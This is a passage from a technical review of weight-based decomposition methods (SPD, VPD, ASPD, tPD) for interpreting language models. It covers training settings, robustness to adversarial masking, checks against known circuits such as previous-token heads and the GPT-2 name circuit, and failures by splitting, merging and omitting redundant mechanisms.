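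Some weakness is acceptable, because a strong enough adversary can exploit harmless noise from inactive circuits. But noise tuned to individual inputs is unlikely to explain all of this damage, because the adversary could adjust about 39,000 strengths and had to use the same values for all 65,536 tokens. Systematic faults seem more likely, perhaps including surplus copies of mechanisms that normally cancel. Applying the same strengths to a fresh batch would help distinguish these explanations.

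Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that a substantially more robust decomposition is possible. They want future work to improve the adversary, which they describe as relatively primitive.

### Training without the adversary

In a control run, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the adversarial loss, kept only random masks, and left the other training settings unchanged. They then compared the two decompositions at different values of $r$, which sets how much of an unused subcomponent remains. Adversarial training improved reconstruction most when $r$ was small and almost all of the unused material was gone.

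Random masks rarely test this case in a large decomposition. Each $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average over 1,000 unused subcomponents typically differs from 0.5 by only about 0.01. A decomposition can therefore come to depend on a background of unused subcomponents that are half active on average, because random masks almost never remove it. In a toy network with few subcomponents, random masks switch off almost all of them much more often, which may be one reason SPD's weakness became apparent only in language models.

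The comparison covers only reconstruction, not the number of alive subcomponents, so it leaves open whether training without an adversary also causes more fragmentation.

VPD is also more robust than transcoders to changes in test conditions. For this comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output, as VPD is trained, and gave each one either the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. When the test matched the training, the best transcoders raised the model's loss by 0.18 to 0.32, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. When per-layer transcoders trained on original activations received activations containing errors from earlier layers, the increase was 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's stayed in the same range as before. The transcoders had learned to work under one set of conditions. VPD's pieces depend less on specific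 conditions because they come from the original weights and are tested under many partial removals during training.

### The effect of each setting

In their training recipe, Bushnaq and colleagues describe how the main settings affect the result:

| Setting | Value in the main run | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weight | 0.0002 | Too low leaves too many subcomponents in use per token; too high causes a collapse with poor reconstruction |
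| Frequency weight | 0.0001 | Raising it lowers the number in use; too low gives fewer subcomponents, with more unrelated roles each |
| Exponent $p$ | Falls from 2.0 to 0.4 | The number in use starts high and drops during training |
| Random reconstruction weight | 0.5 | Keeps training from stalling early and protects average-case accuracy |
| Adversarial reconstruction weight | 0.5 | Improves accuracy under the worst removals |
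| Weight on the size of the residual | 10 million | Raising it brings the sum of the subcomponents closer to the original weights |
| Adversary's updates per training step | 3 | Deeper models may need more, with a lower learning rate for the adversary |
| Capacity | 38,912 | Little effect once it is large enough |

The importance weight and the two learning rates, one for the decomposition and one for the adversary, usually need the most tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the two reconstruction weights fixed and adjust the others. They also recommend not changing the exponent's schedule. They find that early in training, the importance loss predicts the final number of components in use better than the current count does, because that count falls throughout training.

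The total loss is a poor guide to the quality of the decomposition. At the end of the main run it was 24.6, of which about 24.0 came from the penalty on the residual. The reconstruction terms contributed about 0.41 and the importance and frequency terms 0.22. A change that badly damaged the separation of mechanisms could be barely visible in the total.

In the recipe, the suggested capacity is larger than necessary but within about a factor of two of the true number of subcomponents. A trial run can help estimate the true number, because average importance usually drops sharply between alive and dead subcomponents. This advice seems cautious, since the largest run in the capacity sweep had more than 20 times as many subcomponents as were counted as alive and performed about as well as the others.

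A stronger adversary during training should raise the number of subcomponents in use, because fewer would be safe to remove. It might also reduce the number alive by eliminating surplus copies. Both predictions are based on how the loss works, and the recipe includes no measurements of either effect.

### Settings without a published sweep

Most of the training recipe comes from experience during development. Bushnaq and colleagues mention extensive sweeps, but their published comparisons for this model vary only the capacity, the random seed, the adversarial loss and an additional loss on hidden activations. They don't vary the importance weight, frequency weight, exponent schedule, batch size, number of adversarial updates during training or size of the importance predictor. Mayner's later experiments with grouping kept the released losses and training recipes fixed, so they don't test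 these settings either.

The frequency weight is the most important omission, because it is meant to counter merging but can also encourage splitting. A useful sweep would vary this weight at several capacities, with several seeds for each combination. If the number of live pieces rose steadily with the frequency weight, the figure of 6,500 to 7,000 would mostly reflect the researchers' choice of that weight. If the number stayed level over a wide range and the same pieces kept appearing, there would be much better evidence that the boundaries between pieces come from the network.

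## Tests against known circuits and by intervention

Repeated runs can show that a decomposition is stable, but not that it is correct. For some tasks, researchers already know the circuit, the chain of steps a network uses to do the task, and can look for those steps among the decomposition's pieces. They can also remove or rewire a piece and check whether only the expected behavior changes.

### A two-step copying circuit

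Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a small transformer trained to copy. Each input had 64 tokens, including a special marker that appeared once at a random place and again at the end. The network had to output the token that followed the first marker. It had two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs, so it needed two steps:

1. In the first layer, the token after the marker attends to the marker and picks up the information that it comes next.
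2. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies its identity.

SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix and used very few:

| Matrix | Subcomponents used | Where the network needs them |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | 1 | Token after the first marker |
| First-layer key | 1 | First marker, and sometimes other tokens |
| First-layer value | 1 | First marker |
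| Second-layer query | 1 | Final marker |
| Second-layer key | 1 | Token after the first marker |
| Second-layer value | 11, about 5 at a time | Token after the first marker |

This is a good test for splitting, because SPD could have divided any step among dozens of pieces, but a poor one for merging, because each matrix has only one function in this task and there is little to merge.

The 11 value pieces are harder to judge. Christensen and Smith think the network needs several because it has to distinguish 128 tokens, which one direction can't do reliably. The pieces could therefore add up to a single high-rank copying operation, like the pieces of the identity matrix in the earlier toy network. But the toy network needed almost all of its identity pieces on every input, while this one needs about 5 of 11, so different tokens must use different sets. The experiment doesn't show whether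 the pieces are several mechanisms or one.

The first step may also be incomplete. With one query piece and one key piece, the attention score is the product of a number from the querying token and a number from the earlier token, so all querying tokens must rank the earlier tokens in the same order or in reverse. The two pieces can direct one token to the marker, but they can't make every token attend to the one before it. If the original network had learned to attend to the previous token in general, SPD recovered only the part that affects the final answer. This would fit the attention patterns, which differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.385 in the first layer but only 0.002 in the second.

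Christensen and Smith changed SPD in two ways for this experiment. First, they gave the importance predictor access to other tokens. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for interpreting "manager", but a predictor that processes one token at a time might assign both occurrences the same importance. Second, they added a reconstruction loss in which each mask equals the importance, at half the weight of the random-mask loss. This loss alone would permit a lookup table, but they kept the random masks. They found that adding the new loss helped training converge.

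### Two facts in GPT-2 small

They then decomposed GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, using only the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, one was active only on "obe", one only on "Bryant" and one only on "Woods".

With so little data, the method could build a new shortcut in the last layer that wrote "golf" directly and left the earlier layers almost unused. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith used losses computed with a random subset of layers replaced and the rest of the original model left in place. A shortcut is less useful when its layer may not be included, and it may clash with the original layers that remain. They gave these partial losses a weight of 10, compared with 0.1 for the losses computed with every layer or a single layer replaced.

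To test the three pieces, they removed each one's direction from the original weights:

$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat{u}^T W \hat{v})\,\hat{u}\hat{v}^T,$$

where $\hat{v}$ and $\hat{u}$ are the directions the piece reads and writes, scaled to length 1. This sharply lowered the probability of the right sport and had much less effect on 100 unrelated facts. For Bryant, removing both pieces worked best, probably because "Kobe" suggests basketball even without the surname. The two pieces respond to different tokens, so they look more like two routes to the same answer than two fragments of one route.

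However, this kind of removal can't reveal duplicates, because it deletes everything the matrix does from $\hat{v}$ to $\hat{u}$, including the contribution of any other piece with the same directions. It could detect a merge with one of the unrelated facts, but not a merge of several facts about Tiger Woods, because the test sentences include only one fact about him.

### One mechanism across several heads

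The VPD language model offers a test in a network trained on ordinary text. Many transformers have a "previous-token head", an attention head that mostly attends to the token before the current one. In the VPD model, one of the six heads in layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one pair of subcomponents is responsible for this behavior in all of these heads, whereas counting heads would suggest several mechanisms.

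VPD divides each attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key pieces. Apart from a constant scale, the score in head $h$ between a token with activations $x$ and an earlier token with activations $x'$ is

$$\sum_{c,c'} \big(V_{Q,c}^T x\big)\,\big(U_{Q,c}^{h\,T} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,\big(V_{K,c'}^T x'\big).$$

The outer factors measure how strongly each token activates its piece. The middle factor measures how well the two pieces fit together in that head. It includes a rotation $R_\tau$ that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, so a single pair of pieces can favor nearby tokens even if both pieces are always active.

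Query piece 316 and key piece 329, which are both nearly always active, interact strongly at short distances but weakly or negatively at longer ones. Removing query piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. Subtracting only the interaction between 316 and 329 from the attention scores had a similar effect to removing 316.

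This ablation could have detected splitting on the query side. If several query pieces had jointly produced the attention, removing one would have left much of it in place, or removing others would also have reduced it. Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether the heads move the same information, and found that the heads mostly read from and write to different parts of the activation space. The heads therefore seem to share a rule for where to attend but move different information.

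Together with key piece 119, query piece 316 also directs attention to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks, often at longer distances. The query piece is always available for this, but key piece 119 is important on only 16% of tokens, so the key piece determines when attention moves.

Piece 316 could be one general "look back" signal that several keys use, or it could be a merge of two query mechanisms that read the same direction, one for recent tokens and one for punctuation. As in the ping pong network, the sum of the two mechanisms would still have rank one, and merging them would lower the penalties if the model used both on nearly every token. Removing piece 316 can't show which explanation is right, because it would disable both roles either way.

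### Can VPD separate circuits that are always active?

In the LessWrong discussion of VPD, a commenter asked whether the method depends on pieces that matter for only a few tokens, since the most important circuits may be useful on many. Bushnaq and colleagues replied with the previous-token example. They also thought that separating two circuits active on most tokens would lower the training loss, so VPD should in theory be able to do it unless the circuits are always used together. They didn't know whether it could in practice.

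A small calculation supports this answer for some circuits but not others. Suppose the model uses each of two circuits on a fraction $q$ of tokens, independently. If their sum has rank two, the decomposition needs two pieces either way. Correctly separated pieces are each important on a fraction $q$ of tokens. Mixed pieces are each important whenever the model needs either circuit, which is a fraction $1-(1-q)^2$. Separating them therefore saves $2q(1-q)$ important pieces per token:

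| Share of tokens that use each circuit | Saving from separating them (rank two) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.02 |

The saving is always positive, but at 99% overlap it is so small that other training errors could easily outweigh it. If the sum of the two circuits has rank one, separation isn't favored even in theory at this overlap, as in the earlier example of mechanisms that share tokens.

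The previous-token study doesn't establish how well VPD handles this problem. VPD captured one very common behavior, but nobody knew beforehand how many always-active circuits the layer contained.

### Two keys for one query

Key pieces 218 and 485, which the introduction mentioned as possible fragments, both interact with query piece 308. This query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It is usually causally important only if the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem", rather than "she" or "they".

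Key piece 218 responds to "it" in almost any use. Key piece 485 responds most strongly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". The two overlap on "it", where 485 contributes less. In "make it probable", for example, 218 directs attention to "it" but 485 does not.

The value pieces, which carry the information that attention moves, also overlap. The same four are most likely to be important when either key piece is important, but a fifth is associated with 485 and not with 218. Two fragments of one mechanism would be more likely to be associated with the same pieces.

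VPD's penalties and ablation tests also make a surplus copy unlikely. More likely, the network has two partly redundant detectors, or it represents "it" and "there" similarly enough that a piece that responds to one also responds to the other.

That judgment is still based on activation patterns. A better test would remove 218 alone, 485 alone, and then both, and measure the effect on "it is" and "there is" sentences separately. If the two individual removals mainly damaged different sentences, that would suggest two mechanisms. If they damaged the same sentences in the same way, fragmentation would be more likely. The published study describes the pieces' roles but doesn't include this comparison.

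The untidiness may come from the network itself. Key piece 218 and query piece 308 sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a better model might have learned cleaner detectors. A faithful decomposition of this model would have to include its imprecise ones.

### One piece with two uses

The introduction mentioned VPD subcomponents whose use seemed to depend on the sign of their input. These are likely merges, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how many they saw.

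A rank-one piece $uv^T$ writes $+u$ when the activations point along $v$ and $-u$ when they point the opposite way. Later neurons may respond to $+u$ in one context and to $-u$ in another, so the same weights can take part in two otherwise unrelated computations.

The frequency penalty favors separating such uses, but this isn't always possible. If the two sets of inputs differ only in their position along $v$, any piece that reads $v$ will respond to both. Separate pieces for positive and negative inputs would both stay active on every input, because a matrix that responds to an input also responds to its negative. The uses can be separated only if the activations also differ in some other direction that the pieces could read.

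Sorting a piece's inputs by sign is therefore a useful check for merging. It can't detect splitting, because a fragment with a single narrow use would pass the check.

### A known circuit for names

*Weights Read and Write Features* looked for a larger known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. Some detect that "John" is repeated, some reduce attention to it, and some copy the remaining name.

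The researchers used a related method, ASPD, which learns rank-one weight pieces together with sparse features of the activations. Each feature determines when its matching piece is active. The pieces have to reproduce each matrix's output directly, but they don't have to add up to the original weights or withstand random removal, so ASPD lacks VPD's main protection against splitting.

ASPD found pieces that fit the known role of each type of head examined. For example, one head attends from the second "John" to the first. The strongest query and key pieces for this connection both respond mainly to "John", and removing them suppressed the connection. Removing one query piece and one key piece had a similar effect in a head that reduces attention to the repeated name.

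The decomposition also showed possible signs of both fragmentation and merging. Many pieces responded to tokens that follow a name, but only a few mattered for this prompt. The rest could be fragments, or could have more specific roles that nobody has identified. No piece in the relevant head was specific to the token after "John". In the prompt, "and" follows "Mary" and "went" follows "John", and the head has to select "went". A piece that responded equally to any token after a name couldn't make that choice alone, so it may combine several name-specific mechanisms, or other pieces may supply the missing information.

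Comparison with the known circuit can't distinguish between these possibilities because the circuit's components are whole heads. It can confirm that a head's pieces do the right kind of job, but it can't show how many mechanisms the head should contain.

The same researchers applied VPD to single matrices in three models and measured how much the sets of tokens that activate different pieces overlap, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets:

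| Model | Overlap, VPD | Overlap, ASPD | Intruder test, VPD | Intruder test, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Random guessing scores 0.20 on the intruder test, so VPD's pieces had no recognizable theme in the two larger models. Removing the VPD pieces most closely connected to a chosen feature was also no more selective than removing random pieces. These results suggest that VPD may fail in larger models, but they don't establish that it must, because the researchers used the same VPD loss weights for all three models, and those weights can need careful tuning.

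They also removed the ablation losses from a version of VPD that had an extra loss on the matrix's output. Edits became less selective in all three models, but overlap did not change consistently. The overlap result isn't good evidence about splitting, because the score would miss fragments that are active on different tokens.

### Decomposing only chosen inputs

Full decomposition is expensive, which is why Vigouroux and Sharkey developed their targeted method with its catch-all component, called targeted parameter decomposition (tPD). Training alternates between two kinds of data:

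1. On the target inputs, an adversary can remove any amount of the catch-all and of the unused pieces. The remaining pieces must still reproduce the model's output.
2. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on, while random masks partly remove the unused pieces. A penalty discourages the target pieces from being important here.

Without the ordinary text, a method's pieces can contain arbitrary values for weights that never affect the output on the remaining data. In the five-input superposition network, for example, if the data includes only input 2, the weights for the other four inputs have no effect. Adding ordinary data made tPD find one sensible piece in each matrix.

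Even then, with input 2 as the target, tPD found only part of the network's identity matrix, a rank-one piece that passed that input's direction on unchanged. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 as targets, it recovered the whole rank-two matrix. A piece that looks correct can therefore be only the part of a broader mechanism needed for the chosen data.

### Nested targets and random starts

Vigouroux and Sharkey next applied tPD to the four-layer VPD language model, using only "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Python programmers usually complete these with the abbreviations "np" and "pd", and so does the model. The researchers ran tPD on both prompts together and on each one separately. Of the 77 pieces from the joint run, 69 closely matched a piece from at least one single-prompt run:

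| Match for the joint run's pieces | Number |
|---|---|
| numpy run only | 18 |
| pandas run only | 19 |
| Both runs | 32 |
| No strong match | 8 |

This test could detect splitting or merging that changes with the choice of target. For instance, a run on the numpy prompt alone might merge a general Python mechanism with one specific to numpy, while the joint run could separate them because only the general one is active for pandas. The high number of matches suggests such differences were uncommon. But if all three runs split or merged a mechanism in the same way, the resulting components would still match.

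Two joint runs with different random starts also agreed well, especially on the directions the pieces read, but less on the directions that query and key pieces write. Vigouroux and Sharkey suggest the write directions can drift together, because rotating the queries and keys in the same way leaves their attention score unchanged. Adversarial removal should limit this drift, since the learned pieces also have to work alongside the original weights.

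The good agreement between random starts doesn't show that each piece is one mechanism. The two prompts contain so little variety that there may be few ways to decompose them.

### How narrow data causes merging

The full VPD decomposition activates 1,708 pieces on these two prompts, compared with tPD's 77. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to merging. If two pieces in a matrix always activate together and by the same amounts on the target data, one piece can replace them. Suppose the amounts are always 2 and 3. Together the pieces write $2u_1 + 3u_2$, so a single piece that writes this combination gives the same result. The replacement fails on an input where the amounts are 2 and −1, but the target data contains no such input.

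Ordinary text doesn't fully prevent this. The catch-all contains whatever the learned pieces lack, so adding it to the pieces, all at full strength, restores the original weights exactly. A merged piece can therefore be accurate on ordinary text if tPD marks it as important there, although marking it raises the penalty.

The two prompts have three tokens each, and both begin with "import". The model processes text from left to right, so it produces the same activations for that first token in both, leaving five distinct token positions. A matrix acting on five activation vectors can produce at most five linearly independent outputs, so five rank-one pieces are enough to reproduce it on the target data, however many mechanisms it contains. For the model's 24 matrices, 120 pieces are therefore enough. The number that tPD found, 77, may depend more on the prompts than on the number of mechanisms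 in the network.

The count of 1,708 is also unreliable. It works out to at least 342 pieces per position over five positions, well above the average of 205 for ordinary text, and may include many pieces with tiny importances. But comparing the two decompositions is still a useful test for merging, because the full decomposition uses broader data and so has far more opportunities to separate pieces. Identifying which merges occurred would require checking which full-data pieces add up to each targeted piece on the two prompts.

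Vigouroux and Sharkey conclude that researchers need to choose target data that varies enough to separate the mechanisms they care about.

### Removing and swapping completions

In a larger, 12-layer transformer, tPD found 248 pieces for the numpy and pandas prompts. Some affected only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt, and some both.

Removing the numpy-specific pieces suppressed the "np" completion, and removing the pandas-specific ones suppressed "pd". Predictions on other text barely changed (KL divergence below 0.01). For comparison, the researchers also decomposed the model using only the two prompts, with no ordinary text and no catch-all. This decomposition reproduced the completions equally well, but removing any of its pieces made predictions on other text much worse.

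They then tried to exchange the two completions by editing two pairs of prompt-specific pieces in one layer, one pair in the attention value matrix and one in the MLP. Within each pair, they swapped the write directions, adjusted the strengths and left the read directions unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside longer passages of code. Most other predictions changed very little, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for a different reason. The researchers tried only these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best result from many attempts.

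The swap is a stronger test than reconstruction because the training objective doesn't reward it. It could detect a merge with an unrelated mechanism, since redirecting the unrelated mechanism's output should disturb predictions on other text. It couldn't detect a merge of several steps that contribute to the same completion, because the swap would move them together. It also couldn't detect splitting, since exchanging all the fragments of a mechanism would work as well as exchanging the mechanism as one piece.

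The same limits apply to a larger experiment by Vigouroux and Sharkey, which targeted CSS, the language that styles web pages. In the four-layer model, tPD found 1,638 pieces using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, compared with 2 or more on other computer languages and English.

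One piece was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it harmed performance only on CSS. It could be a mechanism specific to CSS, or the part of a general indentation mechanism that handles CSS. Removing it would give the same result in either case, so the experiment can't rule out fragmentation.

### Mechanisms that disappear from the list

A decomposition can also fail by leaving out a mechanism, even if it doesn't fragment or merge the ones it includes. For example, many cars have two separate hydraulic brake circuits, so that one still works if the other leaks. A parts list based on what the car needs in order to stop might include only one of them.

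Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy transformer with two attention layers to copy a number from 1 to 15. During training, they randomly switched off each layer's contribution 40% of the time, always leaving at least one on. Both layers therefore learned to copy, and either was enough for the right answer. When they decomposed the trained network, the method left out many of the attention pieces.

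This follows from the objective. Suppose there are 16 possible tokens with equal scores, and each of two layers adds 10 to the score of the right one. The probability of the right token is then 99.93% with one layer active and almost exactly 100% with both. Treating the second layer as unused therefore adds only about 0.0007 to the reconstruction loss, while treating it as important adds to the minimality penalty on every input.

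Ablation tests don't prevent the method from omitting one of two redundant layers. Once the method keeps one layer, the model's answer hardly changes whether the other is fully on, partly on or off, even if an adversary chooses the combination. The components still add up to the original weights because the omitted mechanism remains in the catch-all or in pieces that the method never marks as important. In principle, two runs could keep different layers and both achieve a low loss.

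This makes omission a third failure, separate from splitting and merging. Even if every listed piece is a correct mechanism, the list could be unsafe to use. If someone tried to remove a fact by deleting all the pieces that seemed to store it, a backup missing from the list could still supply the answer. Real models do contain backups. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, some heads take over copying the name only after researchers disable the heads that normally do it.

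To test for hidden backups, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose comparing the effect of removing a piece from the full model with the effect of removing it from a model containing only the listed pieces. If a backup exists, removal should do little damage in the full model and much more in the reduced one. They flagged pieces whose removal increased KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

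The test flagged many pieces in the toy network, as it should have. It found no clear sign of omissions in the 12-layer numpy and pandas decomposition, but flagged some pieces in the CSS one. It works only when the backup compensates almost completely, so it applies to a small fraction of pieces and would miss a mechanism with a partial backup. It also can't detect splitting or merging, because it measures what is missing from the list, not how computation is divided among the listed pieces.
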